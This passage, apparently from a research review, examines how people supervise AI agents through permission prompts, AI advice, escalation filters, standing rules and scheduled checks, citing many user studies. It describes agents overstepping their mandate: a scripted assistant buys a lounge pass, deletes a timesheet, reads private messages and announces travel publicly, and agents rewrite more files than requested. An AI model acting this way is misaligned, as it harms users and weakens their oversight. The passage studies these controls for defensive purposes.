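The argument for deferring to the AI's recommendation relies on averages. Seven hours of checking for each harmful action is wasteful if the action takes 10 minutes to repair, but worthwhile if it would destroy a company's customer records. The user has to know which kind of request they are facing, and a recommendation to allow it makes them less likely to find out. A quick look at what a command could destroy, before deciding how much to rely on the advice, would take much less work than a full check.

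*Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically that advice can worsen the decisions of even a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable it is. The paper assumes that the person can pay for more evidence after hearing the advice, and it judges the final decisions without subtracting the cost of that evidence. If only two states are possible, such as harmful or harmless, advice never makes decisions worse on average, but with three or more states it can. In one example, a treatment helps severe cases greatly and mild cases slightly but harms a third group. Advice can make a doctor confident enough to skip a test that would have been worth having. With four states, advice can also draw attention away from the distinction that matters most.

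Permission requests can easily have three states: the action is harmless, harmful but reversible, or harmful and irreversible. A recommendation could leave a user fairly confident that they asked for a deletion, so they don't check whether a backup exists. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of harm is possible, but they don't show how often it happens.

Real users also don't know exactly how reliable the advice is, and a user who trusts it too much loses more than one who trusts it too little. In Lijo's model, a user who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they really are loses $6.7\kappa$ per request, including the later damage, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses $1.4\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 30 seconds, these losses are about 200 seconds and 42 seconds. The figures apply when the possible damage is great enough that both users would still do some checking.

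Approving an action without checking it might be sensible for the user and still bad for the team, because the person who saves the effort may not be the one harmed by the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. In the branch example, the user saves half a minute and a colleague loses a week of work.

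Good advice can also make the remaining errors harder for people to catch, by making them rarer. In the example, one in 100 requests is harmful, compared with one in 856 of those that the AI recommends allowing. In a study by Epping and colleagues, students classifying pictures of blood cells missed about half of the cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the pictures. If rarity has a similar effect at permission prompts, $m$ could fall even among users who don't consciously trust the AI.

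Other evidence suggests that people rarely make up for an AI's mistakes when they see its answers first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI was unsure about, and showed some participants the AI's two leading answers. Seeing these answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on the 76 it got wrong. When people saw a wrong answer, they adopted it more than half the time.

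A user can't easily learn from experience whether an adviser is reliable enough to follow without checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 856 "allow" recommendations is wrong, someone would have to examine about 2,600 of them and find no errors. The sample would also have to resemble future requests, including unusual ones. A single user is unlikely to do this, but a company that logs its agents' actions could.

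## Which forms of AI help avoid blind deference

Bad advice does less damage if the user can tell that it is wrong, which depends partly on what the AI shows them, when it shows it, and how much work it takes to check. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of designs. It tested nine forms of AI help on people fact-checking sentences written by AI.

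### Nine kinds of help with fact-checking

The experiments used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave users. Trained fact-checkers determined which sentences were accurate. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, without selecting them for skill at fact-checking.

The AI assistant was a version of Gemini trained to work in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied, and judged whether the sentence was accurate. This let Jain and colleagues show people some of the steps and hide others. One group saw only the search results. A second also saw the selected quotations, which the paper calls evidence. Six more saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, the judgement, and a confidence score. A ninth saw a "debate", with one full argument that the sentence was accurate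 and another that it wasn't. A tenth had no help. The groups averaged 72 people, and each person was in only one group.

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its judgement was right for 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Correct on all 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
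| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Evidence was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgement helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points when it was wrong. A confidence score didn't prevent this drop, although a low score should have been a warning. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a judgement and a confidence score without reasons also did significantly worse than unaided people. People who saw only a judgement did somewhat worse too. That difference fell just short of significance, but this doesn't show that bare judgements are safe.

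Search results alone and the debate made little difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. The debate was twice as long as the next longest form, and people may have ignored it.

Showing people evidence probably avoided overreliance because it gave them no answer to copy. Quotations can also help when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. In a sample of the assistant's output, one source gives an adult's daily need for vitamin C as 40 mg, and another lists 58.8 mg in 100 g of strawberries. If the AI had wrongly judged strawberries a poor source of vitamin C, a reader could still have got the right answer from these numbers.

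This also means that we can learn little from the experiment about what happens when the evidence itself is incomplete or misleading. The last column of the table covers sentences that the AI misjudged, but the quotations may often have been sound. Software had checked that they matched their sources word for word.

Every form of help made people slower. Search results alone added the most time, and evidence also added a lot. Participants in this round took about four minutes per sentence, whereas people in the permission experiments took 8 to 16 seconds per prompt. Jain and colleagues did not report mental workload.

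The researchers tested whether money would make people more careful by offering to double the hourly pay of anyone who reached 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided accuracy from 61% to 67%. But people who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement did much worse on these sentences than unaided people offered the same bonus, so lack of motivation can't fully explain their overreliance.

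The advantage of evidence over a judgement with reasons also depends on how often the AI is right. If $a$ is the share of correct AI judgements, the table implies that the two displays lead to equal accuracy when

$$86a + 45(1-a) = 79.3a + 64(1-a)$$

which gives an $a$ of about 0.74. With a more accurate AI, people would do better with the judgement and reasons, assuming they responded to right and wrong judgements as they did here. Jain and colleagues did find that some other displays beat evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. Evidence alone is therefore most useful for the difficult cases.

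### Sending the uncertain cases to people

The 280 sentences came from a procedure that divided the work between the AI and people. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common judgement. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining answers that gave that judgement. If the share was more than 62%, they kept the AI's judgement. Otherwise, several people rated the sentence and the researchers used the majority vote.

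The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. It was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences it kept, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it passed on. Unaided people scored 71.3% on those 280, so the combined accuracy was

$$\frac{1638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1918} = 89.3\%$$

The AI was more accurate than people overall, but people still improved the combined accuracy by rating only the 15% of sentences that were uncertain. When they had evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of those sentences, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

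The evidence accounts for only part of that last gain. The round that produced the 91.3% was open to people from earlier rounds, who had practised the task. In a later round, practised people with no help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may slightly exaggerate the gain from routing.

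A permission prompt also usually goes to one person, so there is no majority vote to correct their mistakes. With the accuracy of single raters from the experiment with ten groups, the same calculation gives 88.7% for unaided people and 89.6% for people with evidence. Both are only one or two percentage points better than the AI alone.

With routing, people also never see some of the AI's mistakes. The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, and roughly 111 of these were among the 280 that people saw. People didn't see the other 125 because the AI was confident about them, so even perfect human raters could have raised the combined accuracy only to about 93.5%.

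### When practice removes the benefit

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of participants, many of whom now had more experience checking facts. Unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all the sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 uncertain ones.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing people the AI's full output, including its judgement and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Routing still worked. Combined accuracy was 90.3% when people had no help and 90.5% when they saw evidence, but only 88.9% when they saw the full output.

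The AI had not changed, so better raters had less to gain from its advice and more to lose by following it. The aided catch-rate formula likewise implies that the more harmful actions users catch on their own at permission prompts, the better the AI's recommendations must be to help them.

The researchers didn't follow the same individuals throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. Practice may also affect permission decisions differently. A programmer who has answered thousands of permission prompts knows more about commands but may have stopped reading the prompts. Fact-checkers who spend four minutes on each sentence are less likely to develop that habit.

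### Deciding before the advice appears

An interface can hold back its advice until the user has given a provisional answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think before following an AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, to replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

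When the AI was wrong, people chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with immediate advice, 27% with one of the three delaying designs and 49% with no AI at all. The delays restored a little less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Overall accuracy was 57% with a delay and 56% without, which implies that people also benefited less from good advice when there was a delay.

People found the task about equally difficult with and without a delay (2.84 and 2.86 on a five-point scale), though they rated the delaying systems as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64). These results combine all three delaying designs, which didn't differ significantly from one another, so they don't show how much answering first helps by itself.

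*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) varied only whether people judged a case before or after seeing a supposed AI system's assessment. In the study, 150 people read witness statements from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. In the last case, the assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged this case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

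But the first group lost most of this advantage once they saw the wrong assessment. Only 43.2% gave the right final answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the AI's assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer. Most of those who answered wrongly chose "medium", perhaps as a compromise. A permission prompt has no such option, so an unsure user would have to allow or deny the action. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, the two groups again performed almost equally, with 31.3% and 29.5% answering correctly in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

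The first answer could still be useful because it records what the user thought before seeing the advice. Agudo and colleagues suggest having a third party examine disagreements between the person and the AI. For example, if a user initially rejected a deletion that the AI recommended allowing, a colleague could review the command before anyone ran it.

Experts may be better at sticking to a correct first answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they made their own diagnosis first, a difference that wasn't significant. Before seeing any AI advice, they scored 75%. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a more recent trial with difficult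 kidney cases, reports that clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Neither result shows that deciding first is better than seeing the advice first.

In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they decided first and 631 when the AI went first. This difference wasn't significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. The researchers also saw signs that the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, was influenced by what the doctor had already written. An AI that gives a second opinion on a permission request should therefore not see the user's answer before giving its own.

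Under time pressure, people may not wait for the AI's advice. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people made decisions about medical emergencies against a countdown, and the AI's recommendation appeared after a delay. In 31 of the 102 decisions with a wrong recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared, which protected them from bad advice. But the delay was a drawback when the recommendation was right, because 51 wrong answers that people had already given went unchanged and only 15 were changed to the right one.

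Another way to make people think is to ask them a question about the AI's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 participants and AI plans for writing tasks. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, another had to imagine that an important step failed or changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth only had to click to continue. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error.

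Workload ratings, based on NASA-TLX questions, didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who considered the assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who imagined a change, but not significantly fewer than those who just clicked to continue. In a further analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question made accurate feedback less likely. The paper recommends the question to reduce overreliance, but these results don't show that it works better than no question.

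### Making advice cheaper to check

People sometimes follow wrong advice because checking it is as much work as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find the correct one of four exits, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers varied the size of the maze and the way the AI explained its answer.

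In the first study, 340 people saw either the AI's suggested exit alone or the exit with the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. Highlighting the path reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. Other participants got the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw only the exit, presumably because they had to trace every step on the maze to find the mistake.

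Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit, but the group was small. Real software can't mark an error it hasn't detected, but it can put the relevant facts where an error would be easy to see.

A separate study with 76 people estimated how much money explanations were worth to them. Participants placed a higher value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for harder mazes. This is indirect evidence that a good explanation saves effort.

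The same prediction follows from the rule for when a rational user defers to advice. In the earlier example with a 30-second check, the user could accept advice up to 5 percentage points less accurate than their own judgement. If a better display cut the check to 5 seconds, that gap would shrink to less than one point. Unlike a forced delay, a display like this could both save time and reduce deference.

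More recent experiments partly support this account. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people used AI suggestions to make decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that written explanations suit some tasks better than others. On visual pattern puzzles, explanations made people more confident than the AI's answer alone did, but no more accurate. On questions from a law school admission test, people who saw an explanation corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers and accepted 89.2% of its correct ones. People who saw only the answer corrected 27.5% of the wrong answers and accepted 62.5% of the correct ones. Each group had only 20 people.

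Readers can check an explanation of a logic question against the question's text, sentence by sentence, but they have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, as with the written directions through the maze. This difference may also explain why reasoning did harm in the fact-checking experiments, where people often had to look beyond the explanation to find out whether it was true. Fluent writing doesn't reduce that work. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), different explanations changed how much people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones when they saw no explanation.

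Higher stakes have had inconsistent effects. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. But the bonus for fact-checkers didn't prevent overreliance, and in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer and tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. Higher stakes may help only when people have a practical way to check the AI's answers.

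### Three versions of the branch-deletion prompt

These experiments suggest how different kinds of help might affect a person's review of the request to delete fourteen branches from a shared server. Nobody has tested the kinds of help described below at a permission prompt, so their effects are inferred from experiments on other tasks.

Suppose three of the branches contain recent work by colleagues. A bare verdict could read:

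> Recommendation: deny.

The user can act on this verdict in a second without understanding the command. To check it, they still have to find out what the command does, whether it fits their request and who uses the branches, so the verdict saves them work only if they trust it without checking.

A verdict with reasons could read:

> I recommend denying this command. You asked to clean up old branches, but it would delete branches from the shared server, including some your colleagues still use.

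This tells the user where the problem might be, but it doesn't name the branches or give evidence that people still use them, so the user has to look elsewhere to confirm the problem.

An evidence-only version could read:

> You asked to "clean up old branches". This command deletes 14 branches from the shared server. Colleagues changed 3 of them in the past week: [names, authors and dates]. This information came from the server 1 minute ago.

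Here the user has to decide whether the request covered the server and whether deleting the three branches is acceptable, but no longer has to interpret the command or search for the dates. This requires knowing what a shared branch is, so someone who finds Git confusing might be better off with the verdict, provided the AI is usually right.

The versions differ more when the AI is wrong. Suppose it relies on a three-week-old copy of the server's records and misses the recent work. The bare verdict would be "allow". The version with reasons might add that nobody has changed the branches for three months, which sounds convincing and matches the request. An evidence-only prompt would show the same wrong dates, but if it also included "Source: local copy, last updated 3 weeks ago", the user would have a reason to check. Without that line, it could mislead them as easily as the other two. The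 trace studies found a similar problem when a specification listed requirements as met because the agent said they were.

Even accurate evidence isn't entirely neutral, because someone has to choose what to include. Putting colleagues' recent work at the top of a prompt nudges the user to refuse. It should still leave the user freer to disagree than the word "deny" would, because they might see that the three branches are copies their colleagues no longer need.

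Any of these versions could also ask the user for a provisional answer before showing the AI's advice. If that added 5 seconds per prompt, 60 prompts would take 5 minutes longer, and many users would probably start giving the provisional answer without thinking. Asking only before deletions on a shared server might add a few seconds a day. People often abandon a correct first answer when the AI disagrees, so the prompt should keep that answer on screen next to the AI's advice and the evidence.

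## When AI or a standing rule decides which requests reach the user

Better evidence and advice change what a permission prompt contains, but the user still gets just as many prompts. A filter reduces the number by sending only some tool calls to the user for approval. The filter can be a model that judges each call, a set of standing rules, or a system that predicts how the user would answer.

### A thousand tool calls

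Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, of which 10 are harmful. A filter escalates 9 of the harmful calls and 5% of the 990 safe ones, and allows everything else. The user then sees about 58 prompts.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000 | about 58 |
| Harmful calls among them | 10 (1%) | 9 (about 15%) |
| Time at 18 seconds per prompt | 5 hours | 18 minutes |
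| Highest possible catch rate | 100% | 90% |

(The 18 seconds are 8 for the decision and 10 for getting back to work, as in the earlier estimates.)

The user would still save time even if each decision took much longer. At 39 seconds per prompt, the time people needed with a full log of the agent's actions, the 58 remaining prompts would take only 47 minutes.

The effect on safety is less favourable. If the user blocks a share $h$ of the harmful calls they see, the overall catch rate is

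$$0.9 \times h$$

because the tenth harmful call has already run. A user who reviews the short list exactly as well as the long one therefore catches fewer harmful actions than before. Someone who caught 80% of harmful calls without the filter has to catch 89% of those on the short list to break even. Someone who caught 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers, has to reach 15%. A user who already caught more than 90% can only do worse.

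The filter does less harm if it misses the same actions that the user would have missed. If the automated reviewer in Anthropic's experiment had escalated the commands it blocked, and the testers had given the same answers, their catch rate would have fallen only from 13.6% to 13.0%. But the filter would not have improved safety either, because the testers would still have approved most of what it escalated.

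Less repetition is one reason to expect people to review a short list better. Another is that harmful calls are less rare in it, and people miss more of what they seldom see. Escalation is also evidence that a call is harmful. In this example a harmful call is 18 times as likely as a safe one to reach the user, so the ratio of safe to harmful calls drops from 99 to 5.5, and a user who knows this should block on much weaker signs of danger. Detailed evidence also becomes more practical to read. With the ledger interface, each additional harmful action caught took about 90 minutes of extra reading when 1% of requests were harmful. At 15%, roughly the share in this short list, it would take about 6 minutes.

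But the safe calls on the short list are there because they looked suspicious, so they may be harder to tell from the harmful ones. The user still sees five or six false alarms for every real threat, and may learn to approve requests without checking them.

### One simulated day under three systems

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Yan compared a model filter with two other systems. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and travel planning.

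The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding travel insurance for $12, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

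One group decided whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, a language model had judged each action in advance from the task and its context, and participants decided only on those it escalated. The third group first set four standing rules, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran without asking the participants.

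| | Approve every action | Model filter | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The model escalated all seven overreach actions, so any that ran in that group had been approved by a participant. The filter's factor in the catch-rate formula was therefore 1 instead of 0.9, and any improvement in people's review would have raised the overall catch rate. Overreach also made up 70% of this group's prompts, compared with 39% for people who reviewed every action. Yet this group blocked slightly less overreach than they did.

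That last comparison is between raw averages, because Yan tested the rules against each of the other systems but not the filter against approving every action. The uncertainty in the tested comparisons was 11 or 12 percentage points either way, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. The filter also had little to improve in this experiment. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people, and overreach was common even without the filter. The experiment doesn't show what would happen to someone whose list shrank from 1,000 prompts to 58.

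The filter reduced the number of prompts by 44% but the time spent on them by only 16%, again based on raw averages. If people spent as long on the other ten prompts as the first group did, the eight removed prompts had taken less than 3 seconds each. This is plausible, because the model allowed easy actions such as searching the inbox for trip confirmations. The saving would probably be larger for people with other work to do. If getting back to that work took 10 seconds after each prompt, the total would be 322 seconds for approving everything, 220 with the filter and 238 with the rules.

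### Why the rules blocked least

After adjusting for differences between the actions and their order, Yan estimates that people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than people with the filter (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

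Yan at first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone to bring its size closer to the others. These later recruits don't explain the result, because the differences were 25 and 19 points in the original random sample, though it had only 16 people in the rules group.

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the user. Another 16 were "never" rules and 10 were "allow" rules. The 35 people in this group faced a total of 245 overreach actions. The "never" rules blocked 31, the "allow" rules let 15 run, and the "ask" rules sent 199 to the users, who approved 133 of them.

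Participants with standing rules blocked less overreach than the first group because they approved more of the prompts they saw, for each of the seven actions. For example, they approved 48% of the prompts to announce the trip publicly, compared with 21% in the first group. If they had approved prompts for overreach at the first group's 40% rate, they would have blocked about 61% of it, slightly more than that group did, so sending decisions back to users would not by itself have made the rules worse than having no rules. People who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts, which raises the approval rate among the rest, but the overall share of overreach blocked includes everyone and was still much lower than in the first group.

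The experiment can't show why, but a prompt produced by the user's own rule may reassure the user that the assistant is keeping to its limits. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between groups, so their sense of control didn't indicate how much overreach they stopped.

A rule about spending money covers both the ride to the airport and the unwanted lounge pass, so "allow" would allow too much and "never" would block too much, which helps explain why people chose "ask". But even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked nothing useful there, though participants couldn't know that in advance.

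Before the task, participants had also answered two example questions for each category. In 22 cases they gave the same firm answer to both, either "do it automatically" or "never", but they set the matching rule in only 11 of these cases. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule brought up an overreach action of a kind that the participant had earlier said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of these actions.

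Some of these approvals were probably genuine consent. Among people asked to approve each action, 88% agreed to the call to the airport, which the task didn't require but many travellers might welcome. The 39.6% is therefore not comparable with the share of dangerous commands that programmers catch.

### Narrower rules

Narrow rules are easier to commit to. In the branch example, a rule of "never delete anything" would stop the agent from tidying up. A user could more comfortably let it delete local branches already merged into the main version, and require a prompt before any deletion on the shared server.

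ConLeash, the system Li and colleagues built, offers rules of this kind when a prompt appears. For each tool call, it identifies where the input comes from, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call does. For example, once the user has allowed searches of one folder, ConLeash prompts again only for a search elsewhere. Users can also set absolute limits, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. These limits override any permission users grant later.

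On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls. In these tests, catching a call can mean only that ConLeash asked the user, who may still approve it.

The 16 people who tried ConLeash granted lasting permissions 3.5 times as often when the permission was narrow as when it covered a whole tool. This fits Yan's finding that people hesitate to decide on a broad category of requests in advance. It also suggests that it is better to have people write a rule when a specific request comes up than to ask them an abstract question at the start.

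Software still has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a classifier that uses a language model to read a tool's name and description and decide whether it can spend, send, delete and so on. In a simulation with "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked and stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the first figure to 11% and raised the second to 7%. (The participants' rules didn't depend on this classifier, because Yan had fixed the category of every action beforehand.)

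Rules can also fail to catch overreach. Interviewees told Salerno and colleagues that agents had done more than asked while staying within the permissions the interviewees had set. An agent with permission to edit a project's files can rewrite twenty of them when the user wanted one changed. A rule about which folders the agent may edit won't catch this, because detecting it requires comparing the changes with the user's request.

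Yan suggests that a system could watch for patterns in how users answer requests set to "ask" and propose a rule, such as after several approvals of messages to the same person. Users wouldn't have to think of rules themselves. But people also approve requests repeatedly because they are tired, so the system could turn approvals given without attention into a permanent permission. Asking users to confirm each proposed rule helps only if they read that prompt more carefully than the ones that led to it. Michael and Roesner found two proposed systems that update their rules from users' decisions and give users no way to prevent or reverse the change.

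### Predicting the user's answer

A filter can also be designed to answer requests as the user would. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu and colleagues, November 2025) describes such a model for data sharing. Participants in the study decided, for example, whether an imagined assistant could share a passport number with a travel booking service.

The system combined a language model with collaborative filtering, a technique online shops use to recommend products. The language model used the person's earlier decisions, age, education and attitude to privacy, and collaborative filtering added the decisions of people with similar histories. Together, they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

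People had allowed sharing in 69% of the test decisions, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. That program would also have granted every request that people would have refused. The system wrongly granted 15.2% of those requests and wrongly denied 14.8% of the ones people would have allowed. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no earlier decisions to learn from and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier scenarios.

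The errors were concentrated among certain users and types of data. For the fifth of users who were hardest to predict, accuracy averaged 70%. The system did no better than chance for one participant, who shared data freely for travel, health and the smart home but refused to share it for shopping, finance and social media. The system was right about payment details only 59% of the time, mostly because it refused to share them when people would have agreed. Wrong grants were unusually common for employment details and travel history, at 29% each.

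The system could also report its confidence, which allows routing like that in the fact-checking experiments. Its confidence was high on 25.9% of requests, and it was 94.4% accurate on those. If it decided only those requests, it would handle about 259 of every 1,000, get 14 or 15 of them wrong, and leave the user with 741 prompts. That is a modest reduction in prompts for the number of mistakes it introduces.

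These figures come from the easier decisions, because Wu and colleagues tested the predictions only against firm answers of "always share" or "never share". Participants could also decide once and ask the assistant to check again next time. On average they chose "always" for 34% of the data and "never" for 11%, so they left more than half of the decisions open, as most of Yan's participants did with their "ask" rules.

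A system that accurately predicted users' decisions would also repeat their mistakes. When people wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. A system that perfectly predicted the decisions of the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment would have spared them all 18 prompts, but it would have made the assistant no safer, still allowing 40% of the overreach. Prediction is better suited to questions of taste, such as whether to share a music history, than to deletions and payments.

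### When to ask

A system can choose when to interrupt the user, as well as which actions need a decision. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this timing as a problem of minimising time. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, read forward to the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything after that point.

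Each check takes time, but so does a late discovery. In one of the tasks, the agent needed 20 seconds per step to redo its work. If it made a mistake in step 2 of 8 and the user checked only at the end, it had to redo seven steps, which took 140 seconds. A check after step 4 would have reduced this to three steps and 60 seconds. If the agent gets each step right with probability $p$, the chance that its first mistake comes at the $m$th step after the last check is

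$$p^{\,m-1}(1-p)$$

The method multiplies the time lost to a mistake at each step by this probability, adds the time spent on checks, and picks the schedule with the lowest expected total. It schedules more checks when the agent is less reliable or repairs take longer.

Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The scheduled checks cut average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds. They cut time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

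In a questionnaire afterwards, 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks and 63% agreed that the checks lowered their cognitive burden. Individual checks took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider at once. On average, though, people spent only 54 seconds checking results and looking for mistakes, and waited 196 seconds while the agent worked. The 13.5% time saving therefore mainly means that tasks finished sooner, and only partly that people did less work.

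Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end. They did not compare it with approving every step, so the experiment doesn't show how much time or effort it would save users of coding agents, whose usual complaint about permission prompts is that there are too many. The agents' error rates, 7% to 12.5% of steps, were based on the performance of agents in 2025. The same method would schedule fewer checks for the more reliable agents of 2026.

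The method also assumes that people notice a mistake whenever they check, but in the initial observations they failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 attempts. Another assumption is that the agent can repair any damage by redoing the work. That works for a wrong item in a shopping cart, which can wait for the next scheduled check, but not for an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

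*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) proposes that an agent look for ambiguities in a request and resolve them before it starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. If asked to clean up old branches, the agent could ask whether the user meant only those on their laptop. Answering takes a few seconds, interrupts nothing, and could make the later prompt about fourteen branches on the server unnecessary. But the answer would not reveal that a colleague had since worked on one of those branches.

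### What products have adopted

The same survey by Wang and colleagues covers 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fifteen of the products used permission prompts, 16 let people limit what the agent could reach, and 14 supported written policies. To reduce prompts, most relied on "always allow" buttons, permissions that last a whole session, or isolated environments in which actions run freely until they cross the boundary. Isolation requires no AI judgement, and Anthropic reported that it cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But isolation doesn't check whether an action inside the environment is what the user wanted.

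Wang and colleagues found no products that used a model to compare actions with the user's request, and none that estimated risk to decide which actions to escalate. They took this as a sign that companies had found human decisions more reliable. That finding is now out of date. When Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents in May and June 2026, OpenAI's Codex had an optional model that reviewed actions in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode, which compares actions with what the user asked for, had become the default by August.

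One argument in the survey, which doesn't depend on the count, is that a request often leaves out something only the user knows, and a more capable model can't recover information nobody gave it. That is a reason to ask the user when a request is unclear, but it doesn't require a prompt for every action.

Users can't always tell that a filter is operating. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner chose the setting "Needs approval" and found that the software sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling them. They could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex had a visible switch for model review, but it applied to every tool in the session, so users could not let the model review file edits while making the decisions about emails themselves.

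Permissions were also easier to widen than to narrow. Wang and colleagues found only two products that let users narrow an agent's permissions again. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, Michael and Roesner could not revoke access to a folder within the app after granting it, and old sessions still had access when reopened. A user in this position sees fewer prompts over time, without knowing how many of the missing ones a filter handled and how many stopped because of a permission they granted weeks ago.

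## When an AI decides in the user's place

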